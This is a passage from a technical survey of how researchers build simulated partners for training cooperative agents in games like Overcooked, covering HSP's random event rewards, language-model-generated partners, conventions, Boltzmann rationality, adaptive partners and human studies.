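Yu and colleagues' construction leaves one number free for every state: the reward for the partner's most likely action there. More generally, suppose $R_w$ explains a policy beside a particular ego agent. Then for any function $f$ of the state, so does

$$R'_w(s,a) = R_w(s,a) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The extra terms raise the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $f(s)$, and so leave the choice between them unchanged.

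Simple event weights have the same problem. In the onion-only kitchens, HSP's lists include −10 for taking an onion from the dispenser and −10 for putting one in the pot. Suppose a fetch-averse cook has only the first weight and a pot-averse cook has only the second.

| What the cook does | Fetch-averse | Pot-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an onion from the dispenser and puts it in the pot | −10 | −10 |
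| Puts an onion in the pot that the other cook left on a counter | 0 | −10 |
| Takes an onion from the dispenser and leaves it on a counter | −10 | 0 |

If each cook carries every onion from the dispenser to the pot, their rewards are the same apart from a slight difference in discounting, and a researcher could not distinguish the cooks using records of such games. But a good ego agent would help them differently, fetching onions for the fetch-averse cook and filling the pot for the pot-averse one. A reward function that reproduces a partner's past behaviour may therefore still wrongly predict what the partner does beside a new agent.

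When Yu and colleagues sampled weights at random, many of the trained partners were alike, which they attribute to one policy being optimal for many rewards. They kept 18 of the 36 partners, adding one at a time the partner whose event frequencies differed most from those of the partners already chosen.

Every fixed policy fits some reward function, so we can't predict how a partner will behave just by assuming that the partner has a reward function. We also need the list of events and the distribution of their weights. For example, a researcher who samples a weight of 20 for tomatoes predicts that some people will walk a long way for them, and a study of people could show this to be wrong.

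### Letting language models write the rewards

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable events for HSP requires domain knowledge. They suggest learning rewards automatically or taking the distribution of rewards from human data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge much the same about their own events and propose using large language models to write the rewards. Handmade partners are still in use, however. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) followed ZSC-Eval and other earlier work in building 24 candidate partners for each layout of a cooking game, and tested its agent with 12 of them.

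*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues for replacing handwritten rewards with plain-language descriptions that a language model turns into reward code. Its example is the instruction that robots should work together efficiently without collisions, which it describes as more expressive than any scalar function. But the code still produces a single number at each step, so even an outright ban on collisions becomes a penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

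*CRAFT* (2025) uses a language model to write rewards for teams of robots. A second model watches the trained robots, and if they fail, a third suggests changes to the reward. This works best when success is visible, as it usually is for a team's task. When the reward describes a stranger's preferences, a model can check only that the agent standing in for the stranger matches the description, so a description that fits no real person could still pass.

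*LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents SemDiv, a method for generating partners. A language model describes a new way of cooperating and translates the description into a reward function. SemDiv then trains a partner on that function and keeps the partner only if its behaviour is meaningful, new and consistent with the description. Li and colleagues tested the resulting agents in four environments, with five unfamiliar partners in each. They report better coordination than with earlier methods, and some partner behaviours that those methods could not produce.

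Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested in *PopGen* whether the reward is needed. Their language model also starts with descriptions, such as a cook who specialises in getting onions into the pot, but then writes a program that chooses the partner's actions directly. In one experiment, they made partners from the same set of descriptions both with programs and by training on rewards that a language model wrote, as in SemDiv. A model that can interpret images then judged from screenshots and game records whether each partner behaved as described.

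| Partners made from | Games that matched the description, average | Overcooked | Foraging game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 66% | 63% | 61% |
| Written rewards | 43% | 41% | 13% |

So partners with written rewards failed to show the intended behaviour in more than half of the games. This does not contradict Lemma 5.1, since a suitable reward may exist even if the language model did not find it. The failures could come from badly written rewards or from training that failed to maximise good ones, and the figures do not distinguish between the two.

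The comparison may favour programs, because PopGen rewrites each program until the judging model accepts enough of its games or the attempts run out. But Teiletche and colleagues also trained ego agents with each set of partners and tested them with scripted partners from neither set. The agents trained with programs scored higher on average in all four environments, and this result does not depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues preferred rewards to handwritten rules partly because rewards take much less work to write, but that advantage largely disappears once a language model can write the rules.

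Neither method shows that the descriptions fit real people. In PopGen, a language model grades each description partly on whether a real player would plausibly play that way. Teiletche and colleagues tested without human players and say that a human study is still necessary. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) instead began with observations of human teams in a cooking game, and found that they differed in, for example, how they divided the work. It then generated prompts for language-model agents that varied in the same respects. Researchers still have to choose those respects by hand, but here they based the choice on how people played.

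## From a partner's reward function to a partner's behaviour

To turn a reward function into a partner, Wang and colleagues train two policies side by side. One player, the future stand-in, receives the partner's reward, which is the game's own score plus the event weights. The other player, a companion, receives only the game's score. Training repeats three steps:

1. The two policies play a batch of games together.
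2. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compares the result of each action with a running estimate of how well that player usually does from the same situation.
3. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the estimate and less likely if it turned out worse, and limits how far a policy can move in one update. It does this for each player separately, using that player's own reward.

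The partner and a companion are trained together towards an approximate Nash equilibrium. The partner's policy is then used as a stand-in for a future partner, and the companion's policy is an estimate of the best response to it. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, from October 2026, still trains each partner together with its best response.

This kind of training is not guaranteed to converge, because each player learns as if the other were fixed while the other is also changing. Wang and colleagues expect it to work because the partner's reward still includes the game's score, so both players have a reason to cooperate. They cite research on Markov potential games, in which one function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. Their own game has that property only if the event bonus splits into a part that depends on the partner's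 policy and a part that depends on the companion's. It usually doesn't, because the number of onions one cook can put in the pot depends on how many the other has already put there.

If training does reach an equilibrium, the stand-in maximises its reward beside its companion, but not necessarily beside anyone else. If the companion always served the soup, the stand-in may never have learned to. It may then wait next to a full pot when paired with an ego agent that leaves serving to others, whereas a person with the same reward function would soon pick up a dish and serve the soup.

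The reward hypothesis does not justify inferring a partner's behaviour from its reward function, since the hypothesis could be true of a cook who wants to serve soup but never manages to. Bowling and colleagues write that "the expression of goals is distinct from the behaviors that emerge in their pursuit". They also object to defining goals through behaviour, because that would leave intelligence with little to do except carry out a given policy. On their account, getting from a goal to behaviour takes computation, which two partners with the same goal may do differently or unequally well.

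### Conventions

Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow passage, and each keeps to their own left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets 0.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Ego agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Two partners can have the same reward function even though one always keeps left and the other always keeps right. Each is in a Nash equilibrium with a companion that makes the same choice. An ego agent has to keep left with the first and right with the second, and knowing their reward function exactly would not help it choose.

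Accidents early in training decide which partner the procedure produces. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the companion and the partner keep left. Their expected reward is

$$xy + (1-x)(1-y),$$

and increasing $x$ changes it at the rate $2y - 1$. If the partner starts at $y = 0.51$, the companion gains by keeping left more often, which gives the partner a stronger reason to keep left too. A start at 0.49 leads to the opposite convention.

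The same thing happens in richer games. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must make one of three salads without talking, each supplying one ingredient. Nine agents each trained jointly with a partner, all on the same shared reward. They succeeded in every game with that partner, but in only 18.75% of games with partners from outside their own training. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together, so they must have differed in more than their choice of salad.

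One remedy is to repeat the training with many random seeds, the numbers that determine its chance events. This works well in the passage game. If each run is equally likely to end on either side, the chance that ten runs all end on the same side is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%.

Changing the seed is less likely to produce partners with different conventions when one convention is better than another. In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) give an example in which both players get 2 if they both choose $a$, 1 if they both choose $b$, and 0 otherwise. Both matching choices are equilibria, since neither player gains by switching alone. If $x$ and $y$ are now the players' probabilities of choosing $a$, the expected reward is $2xy + (1-x)(1-y)$. It changes with $x$ at the rate $3y - 1$, which is positive when $y > 1/3$.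 Two policies that start near 50% therefore both move towards $a$, whatever the seed. A thousand runs might not produce one partner who uses $b$, although two people could easily have got used to it. This may partly explain why every partner that Yu and colleagues trained on the score in Distant Tomato cooked onion soup.

Researchers can also select or train partners to differ from one another. Whether this captures conventions depends on how they measure difference. Yu and colleagues compare how often each event happens in a partner's games. In a symmetrical ring-shaped kitchen, a clockwise cook and an anticlockwise cook may pick up the same number of onions and serve the same number of soups, so researchers using this measure would treat them as duplicates and could discard one. Wang and colleagues instead count events in the best responses to the partners, but those counts could also be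 the same for both cooks.

Measures that compare individual actions would distinguish the two cooks, but they also count differences that hardly matter, such as which way a cook faces while waiting. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe the further difficulty that a population needs enough variety to prepare an agent for real people, but not so much that the agent cannot cooperate with all its members.

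People can also agree on a convention while they play. OvercookedV2 includes tasks in which the partners' signals may be incompatible. According to the grading scheme in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the right strategy for these tasks is to use feedback from deliveries to establish a protocol and adapt it. A correct delivery earns 20 points and an incorrect one loses 20, so both players can tell whether they have understood each other. If a stand-in cannot change its signals, only the ego agent can adapt.

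### Imperfect rationality

Even a partner with no conventions to learn may pursue a goal badly. The usual model of this is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and $\beta$ sets how strongly value affects choice. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. The entropy bonus in Yu and colleagues' proof gives the same formula, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$.

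Suppose a cook can serve a soup, worth 10, fetch an onion, worth 8, or stand still, worth 5.

| Action | Value | Probability at $\beta = 0.1$ | Probability at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the soup | 10 | 41% | 88% |
| Fetch an onion | 8 | 34% | 12% |
| Stand still | 5 | 25% | 0.6% |

The two columns describe colleagues who have the same preferences but behave very differently. Doubling every reward would change these probabilities in the same way as doubling $\beta$. Since a preference relation determines a reward function only up to a positive scale factor, even a complete account of the cook's preferences doesn't determine how reliably the cook will act on them.

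The model has some theoretical support. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a derivation in which a person starts out indifferent between actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good. The best policy for such a person has the Boltzmann form, and $\beta$ reflects the effort available. Researchers have used the model to explain how people place bets and which parts of an advert they look at.

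How well a reward function predicts a partner's behaviour depends on the situation. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,900 people and recorded 93,460 choices in 2,416 games. In each game, two players chose between two options for money, with the payoffs shown on screen. Players got no feedback and faced a new opponent each time, so the data show how people treat strangers at a first meeting.

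Zhu and colleagues scored each theory on a scale where 0% means predicting no better than chance and 100% means predicting as well as a neural network trained on the choices.

| Model of the players | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Boltzmann noise, risk aversion and one step of reasoning about the other player | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with noise that varies from game to game | 96% |

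Noise therefore helps a great deal, but a single value of $\beta$ is not enough. People chose less reliably in games that were harder to work out. They also took longer over those games, and in a follow-up experiment with 500 new games they felt less certain about the harder ones. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) similarly proposes letting $\beta$ depend on the state in sequential tasks. For example, a cook might choose reliably when the counter is empty but erratically when two pots finish at once.

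The low score for equilibrium is a reason for caution about training stand-ins towards an equilibrium, although the comparison is not exact. Zhu and colleagues' players made a single choice and in many games had conflicting interests, whereas two cooks share most of their interests and watch each other for hundreds of steps.

The Boltzmann model did much worse in Overcooked. Laidlaw and Dragan used Carroll and colleagues' recordings of two people playing together in three of the kitchens to test how well several models predicted each next action. The Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing in any of the kitchens, and neither was a policy trained through self-play.

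Laidlaw and Dragan blame the Boltzmann model's assumption that mistakes are independent, which means that what someone did earlier gives no information about what they will do later in the same state. Their example is a person who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. Suppose the direct route is worth 2, the detour is worth 1, and $\beta = 1$. The model gives the direct route a probability of 73% on both the first day and the fifth.

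Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies, so that a policy with expected return $J(\pi)$ has a probability proportional to $e^{\beta J(\pi)}$. For a simple version, suppose the walker has a habit of either going direct or taking the detour, and follows it 90% of the time. The direct habit has an expected return of $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9$ a day, and the detour habit has an expected return of 1.1. With $\beta = 1$, the model initially gives the direct habit a probability of 69%. Each detour multiplies the odds of the detour habit by nine, so after four detours that habit is almost certain and the model gives the detour a 90% chance on day five.

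In the kitchens, this model predicted people nearly as well as a network that had learned from recordings of human play. It needed no recordings in advance, because it learned each person's habits during a game of less than three minutes. But it had to be given the reward function, and Laidlaw and Dragan tested it as a training partner only with a simulated human. They also point out that the Boltzmann model's failure is a problem for inferring a partner's reward from behaviour. If the model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, using it to work backwards from their behaviour will give the wrong reward.

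Stand-ins trained with PPO have habits, since a frozen policy makes the same mistakes in every game. To get mistakes on a larger scale, researchers use *checkpoints*, copies of a policy saved before training was complete. For each partner they select, Wang and colleagues add a checkpoint that earns about half the full return when it plays with the partner's best response. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests agents with early, intermediate and final versions of each partner.

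A checkpoint with a low score does not necessarily behave like a human beginner. If the full return is ten soups, a cook who works at half speed, one who stops halfway through the game and one who ruins every other soup can all deliver five, but each needs a different kind of help. Programs also learn skills in a different order from people. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* mentions that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by self-play, discovered very late in training a strategy that teachers typically show to beginners. An early version of such a program could be strong in some respects and still lack something that human beginners usually learn early.

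Practice with weak partners may help anyway. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a variety of deliberately suboptimal partners, then had 40 people play 60-second games with these and other agents. The agents coordinated well with people, although scores were generally lower than when both players were programs, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience of Overcooked. An agent trained with many kinds of weak partners may cope with new kinds, even if none of its training partners made mistakes as people do. This supports using checkpoints for training, but gives less reason to treat an agent's score with checkpoints as a prediction of its score with beginners.

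*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise of any kind is too narrow a model of behaviour, because people act for reasons and use rich concepts to judge what to do. A cook might leave the last onion for a partner because taking it would be rude. A researcher could add a weight for that event, but would first have to recognise that the cook's choice was not a mistake.

### Partners who adapt

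Someone who bumps into a colleague twice in the passage will probably try the other side. A policy that depends only on the current state of the kitchen cannot represent this, because that state does not include the earlier collisions. The stand-ins that Yu and colleagues trained have this limit because their networks have no memory of earlier steps.

Suppose the passage game repeats many times, and some stand-ins always keep left while the others always keep right. The ego agent can learn to do very well by copying the side its partner chose in the previous round. It may collide in the first round, but it passes every time after that.

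Now suppose it meets a person who has had the same idea. If one starts on the left and the other on the right, both switch, collide again, and switch back:

| Round | Ego agent | Person | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | left | 0 |
| 3 | left | right | 0 |
| 4 | right | left | 0 |

The agent and the person keep colliding forever. The agent would do better if it kept left and let the person adapt, but that strategy fails half the time with the fixed stand-ins, so training with them rewards the habit that causes the collisions.

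Biswas and colleagues found a similar effect in the salad game. Agents from earlier methods succeeded in about 95% of games with fixed partners, but in only 35% to 56% of games with partners who adapted, depending on the method. These agents committed to a salad before their partner did in only 23% to 46% of games, which led to deadlocks and failed coordination.

Giving stand-ins a memory would not be enough to make them adapt. A partner that trains with one companion can learn that companion's habits once, and has nothing to gain from watching for others. Biswas and colleagues therefore changed who trains with whom:

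1. They wrote several fixed cooks by hand, with different choices of salad.
2. They trained partners with a selection of these cooks, without telling the partners which cook they had. The partners learned to wait, and committed to a salad after the fixed cook in 85.5% of games.
3. They froze the partners and trained the ego agent with them. It learned to take the lead, and committed first in 79.6% of games.

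The players had the same task reward at every level, so the difference between waiting and leading came from the company they trained in.

Biswas and colleagues tried this training with six network designs, including their own. Agents trained only with fixed partners succeeded in 35% to 63% of games with new adaptive partners, compared with 68% to 92% for agents trained with adaptive partners. The test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, with different seeds, so the method may work less well with partners produced in other ways.

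A study with people avoids that problem. Each of 25 participants played two rounds of five games with the new agent and two with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. The teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE. Success also tended to rise during a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. Training probably accounts for much of the gap between the agents. They also differed in design, but the two designs did about equally well with simulated partners once both had trained with adaptive partners.

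People can also hide an agent's faults by adapting to it. Yu and colleagues point out that people told to score as highly as possible may adjust to the AI, so in the part of their human study that gave this instruction, they looked at how the pairs played as well as the scores. A stand-in that never adjusts would make an inflexible agent look worse than it would with people, and would make an agent that relies on copying look better.

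Modelling partners as learners is a good answer to much of this, but the modeller still has to choose how they learn. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, show that this choice matters. In one of their examples, matching the partner's side earns 2 and failing to match earns 0, but the partner can also stop and wait, which earns 1 whatever the ego agent does. One kind of partner keeps left until the ego agent first keeps right, and then waits for ever. Another keeps right until the ego agent first keeps left, and then does the same. An ego agent that knew which kind it was facing would earn 2 in every round. An agent that doesn't know can do no better than guess, for an average of $\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1.5$.

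Few colleagues bear a grudge like that, so Loftin and Oliehoek also considered forgiving partners. With these, if the ego agent commits to an action for good, its long-run average payoff is the same whatever it did before. No learning method works reliably even then. In a matching game with $N$ actions, where a match pays 1, they prove that for any method there is a forgiving partner with whom it falls short of the best fixed action by an average of nearly

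$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

or more. This is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten. The partner achieves this by requiring longer and longer commitments before its behaviour settles, so the ego agent never finds out what a commitment would have earned.

A sensible learner can cause a mild version of the problem. In *fictitious play*, a player chooses the best response to how often the other player has taken each action so far. If the ego agent has kept left 100 times, a partner that learns this way will not switch until the ego agent has kept right more than 100 times. An ego agent that tries keeping right for 50 rounds collides every time and may wrongly conclude that this partner will never switch.

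These results rule out an agent that can cooperate with every possible learner, but people are only some of the possible learners. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek suggest training with a narrower class of learners, which learn to do nearly as well as the best response to any fixed partner and cooperate efficiently with one another. They can do both by following a shared convention while it works and switching to a method such as fictitious play when it fails. These requirements still permit arbitrary conventions. For example, a group could begin every game with a secret sequence of moves and treat anyone who gets it wrong as an outsider.

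### Partners whose goals change

A stand-in keeps the same event weights for the whole game, but people get bored, notice that time is running out, or decide to go along with what their partner seems to want. An AI assistant may also change what its user wants.

One fixed reward function can represent some of these changes if the state includes extra information. If a cook tires of tomato soups after five of them, the state can include a count of the soups. If the change comes at a set time, the state can include the time.

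However, a policy trained on a reward that changes during a game plans for the change in advance. Suppose a cook values only tomato soup for the first 200 steps and only onion soup after that, and either soup takes 20 steps to cook. At step 190, the trained policy fills an empty pot with onions, because a tomato soup would be ready too late to be worth anything. A person who doesn't know their taste is about to change would still put in tomatoes. At step 210, they would have a soup they no longer want, and the ego agent would have to cope with someone who might throw it away.

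The person's behaviour violates dynamic consistency, one of Pitis's axioms. One reward function can describe the person before the change and another after it, but no single reward function makes their behaviour optimal throughout. A researcher could imitate the change by switching the stand-in from one trained policy to another mid-game. The reward functions do not determine when the switch should happen or what should trigger it, so the researcher would need data on how people change their minds.

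A change in a partner's behaviour is hard to interpret because their immediate goal can change while their preferences stay the same. *Latent goal models for dynamic strategic interaction* describes a method that estimates players' intentions from moment to moment, using rhesus macaques in a computer game where one controls a shooter and the other a goalkeeper. The estimated goals are positions on the screen that a player is heading for, and they can change many times while the player still wants to score or to prevent a score. Similarly, a cook who turns from the onions to the dishes may have new preferences, or may only have noticed that the soup is ready.

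An ego agent may not need to know why its partner's behaviour has changed. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an agent that predicts what its partner will do next and acts accordingly. If a soup is ready and the agent expects the human to deliver it, the agent prepares onions for the next pot. With real people, this agent had the highest average score in all five kitchens, ahead of versions that made no predictions or used them less directly. Such predictions can track a change in behaviour whatever its cause, but only after the partner has begun to act differently.

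## Training an agent with partners made from reward functions

Training an ego agent for unknown partners usually takes two stages. Researchers first build a pool of partners and freeze them. They then train the ego agent by drawing a partner at random for each game and raising the average return,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \pi_i),$$

where $\pi$ is the ego agent's policy, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ are the partners in the pool and $J$ is the pair's expected return under the game's own reward. The ego agent remembers the game so far, so it can learn to recognise what kind of partner it has and respond accordingly. It has no reason to learn how to help a kind of partner that the pool doesn't contain, so methods differ mainly in how they fill the pool.

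### Pools in which everyone wants the same score

Fictitious co-play (FCP), by Strouse and colleagues (2021), builds a pool of partners by training several policies through self-play from different random seeds and adding two earlier checkpoints of each. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), by Zhao and colleagues, adds a bonus for variety, which is larger when an action is harder to predict without knowing which member of the pool is acting. Trajectory diversity (TrajDiv), by Lupu and colleagues, gives a bonus when the members' games unfold differently.

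All three methods train partners on the task reward, here the points for soup. The bonuses reward a partner for differing from the rest of the pool, not for having any particular taste, and they can be small. In Yu and colleagues' version of MEP, the bonus is 0.01 times the entropy, which cannot exceed $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ with six actions. Over 400 steps, the bonus adds up to at most about 7 points per partner on average. A partner might take a different route round the kitchen for 7 points, but it would not give up a 20-point soup to use tomatoes.

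### How HSP fills its pool

Of the 36 partners in HSP's pool, 18 have private rewards. Yu and colleagues selected these partners for their different event counts and call them *biased*. The other 18 come from six MEP policies, each taken at the beginning, middle and end of training.

To select the biased partners, Yu and colleagues pick one at random and then keep adding the one that most increases the variety of the selection. Their measure of variety for a selection $S$ is

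$$\sum_{i,j \in S}\sum_k c_k\,\lvert N_{ik} - N_{jk}\rvert,$$

where $N_{ik}$ is the average number of times event $k$ happens in partner $i$'s games, and $c_k$ is 1 divided by the largest such number for any candidate. Suppose partner A puts 30 onions in the pot and takes no dishes, B puts in 27 and takes one dish, and C puts in 3 and takes ten. If these are the only candidates, B differs from A by $3/30 + 1/10 = 0.2$ and C differs from A by $27/30 + 10/10 = 1.9$. A selection that starts with A therefore adds C next.

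The biased partners are all fully trained, so any deliberate variation in skill comes from the MEP half. Training the ego agent on this mixture was unstable when Yu and colleagues used 50 or 100 games at a time, and it failed completely in three of their five kitchens. They settled on 300 games at a time.

Because the ego agent trains on the game's score, it learns to accommodate a preference only when that earns points. If a partner has put two tomatoes in a pot, adding a third leads to a 20-point soup and adding an onion ruins it, so the ego agent should learn to add a tomato. But if the pot is empty, the score gives it no reason to start a tomato soup just because its partner would like one.

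In Distant Tomato, Yu and colleagues also gave ego agents extra rewards during training, including 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and still had room, and −15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. In the other kitchens such rewards faded to zero, but here they only fell by half, so the ego agents never trained on the score alone. The rival methods used the same extra rewards, but an agent whose partners cook only onion soup rarely gets the chance to help finish a tomato soup. HSP's results in this kitchen therefore depend on both the extra rewards and the pool.

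### Tests with imitated people

Yu and colleagues first tested their agents with the models that Carroll and colleagues had trained to imitate people's moves. These models work only in kitchens without tomatoes. The table gives scores averaged over both starting positions. It includes two variants of HSP that Yu and colleagues trained to see what each part of the pool contributes.

| Method | Pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
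|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | – | 113 | 100 | 55 |
| FCP | 36 on the task reward | 243 | 161 | 94 |
| TrajDiv | 36 on the task reward | 242 | 146 | 57 |
| MEP | 36 on the task reward | 248 | 163 | 110 |
| HSP | 18 from MEP, 18 biased | 259 | 160 | 107 |
| HSP without MEP partners | 36 biased | 264 | 158 | 97 |
| HSP without filtering | 18 from MEP, 36 biased | 260 | 139 | 84 |

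HSP beats MEP only in Asymmetric Advantages, where it leads by about half a soup. Careful implementation made a much bigger difference. Yu and colleagues' own version of FCP, a method already two years old, scored more than twice the best published result in that kitchen.

Yu and colleagues suggest that HSP's gains are small because the imitations are too narrow. They compared the imitations with the original human games by the share of onions each player put in the pot and the share of soups each player delivered. People divided the work in many more ways than the imitations did.

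The variants give little evidence that biased partners help in these kitchens. Replacing half of an MEP pool with biased partners made almost no difference in two kitchens, and using only biased partners lowered the score in Counter Circuit. Yu and colleagues conclude that near-duplicate partners are harmful, because the unfiltered pool did worst in two kitchens. But the pool of 36 biased partners contains the same duplicates and did better in both. Adding 18 MEP partners to that pool lowered the score by 19 points in Coordination Ring and 13 in Counter Circuit, and duplication does not explain these drops.

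Yu and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons in the kitchens with tomatoes, where biased partners should matter most. The closest substitute is the comparison between HSP and MEP in those kitchens, since half of HSP's pool comes from MEP.

### Tests with scripted partners

To test stronger preferences, Yu and colleagues wrote simple programs that do one or two things over and over, such as putting tomatoes in the pot.

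| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | FCP, MEP and TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in the pot | 15.6–23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Half the time puts in tomatoes, half the time delivers soup | 164.8–180.4 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in the pot | 225.8–282.6 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | Half the time puts in tomatoes, half the time delivers soup | 295.7–329.1 | 324.5 |
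| Counter Circuit | Puts onions on counters | 63.7–88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Puts dishes on counters | 53.0–57.2 | 78.5 |
| Coordination Ring | Puts onions on counters | 109.1–124.0 | 121.2 |

The first row is the clearest evidence for private rewards. With a cook who only adds tomatoes, the HSP agent's team serves about 14 soups, compared with about one for the other teams.

The test favours HSP in one respect, because Yu and colleagues designed both the scripts and the list of weights with tomato lovers in mind. They did make sure that no scripted partner was in the training pool, and by their event counts the scripts in Distant Tomato were unusually distinctive. But the result supports training on private rewards when the designer has guessed the right preference, and it is weaker evidence about preferences that nobody thought to list.

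### Tests with 60 volunteers

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 18 to 30, over 90% of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents, without knowing of any target score, and ranked them by helpfulness. Each then played 24 games, trying to score as high as possible. The agents paused for seven steps before each move, because volunteers in earlier trials had disliked partners that moved much faster than they did.

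People ranked HSP above every other agent in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, Coordination Ring, they ranked MEP first, although HSP was the only agent there that made way for people trying to get past.

The scores are less one-sided.

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 327.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 |
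| Counter Circuit | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 |
| Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
| Many Orders | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |

With human partners, HSP had the lowest average score in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that Yu and colleagues used to motivate the method. The differences were small compared with the variation between games (a standard deviation of roughly 60 to 80 points), so this is not evidence that HSP was worse. But HSP showed nothing like the advantage it had with the scripted tomato cook.

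In that kitchen, the HSP agent wrongly added an ingredient to a pot that already contained some tomatoes 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 times for the other agents. It correctly added a tomato to such a pot 1.41 times per game, which the others never did. Volunteers generally agreed that it was the best partner there.

Better cooperation did not raise the score, likely in part because tomato soup earns points more slowly than onion soup. When people favoured onions, the HSP teams averaged 340.3, close to FCP's 343.7. The HSP average over all games was 318.8, so the average for the remaining games must have been below that. An agent that helps with tomatoes makes it easier to keep cooking them, while an agent that spoils every tomato soup gives people who want points a good reason to switch to onions. The score therefore partly penalises the agent for respecting a preference,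 and the volunteers' rankings are a better measure of what HSP was built to do.

HSP's large gains in score had other causes. In Many Orders, a good team uses all three pots, but the other agents mostly ignored the middle one, collecting 1.3 to 2.0 soups from it per game compared with 5.6 for HSP. In Counter Circuit, only HSP could pass onions across the middle counter from either side. Both habits earn more points, so partners trained on the score alone could in principle have learned them. This suggests that random event weights also help by pushing partners into useful behaviour that ordinary training fails to find, whether or not anyone prefers that behaviour.

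### Partners learned from recordings

Carroll and colleagues use recordings of people in place of the reward function. Yu and colleagues did not include an agent trained this way in their study with volunteers, so the study does not show whether it would have done better or worse than HSP.

Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in a method called GAMMA, which trains a *generative model* on recorded games played by people, simulated partners or both. The model compresses each player's behaviour into a short list of numbers and learns to reproduce the player's moves from that list. Given new lists, the model produces new partners, including some whose behaviour is intermediate between that of recorded players.

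Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, went a step further with a method called TALENTS. They group the lists of numbers into clusters, treat each cluster as a type of partner, and train the ego agent to respond differently to each type. During a game, the agent keeps a weight for each type and updates it after every move. If type $c$ gave probability $p_c$ to the action that the partner actually took, the update is

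$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, p_c^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of types, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\alpha$ is a small share that the agent redistributes equally.

The redistribution matters when a partner changes strategy. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and there are two types, and that at every step the correct type gives the observed action a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. Without redistribution, each step multiplies the odds in favour of the correct type by 4, so if the partner switches type after 100 steps, the agent needs another 100 to return to where it started. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the odds level off at about 149 to 1, and four steps of the new behaviour are enough to reverse them. When Li, Shi and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version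 of the agent without redistribution failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

Once TALENTS has recordings of partners, it doesn't need a reward function for each one, but it still needs partners to record. A longer account of the method, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), compares three sources of 24 simulated partners: FCP, MEP, and policies trained on event weights as in ZSC-Eval. The table gives scores with 12 new partners for TALENTS and for a plain agent that trained directly with the simulated partners.

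| Agent and source of partners | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS, FCP | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
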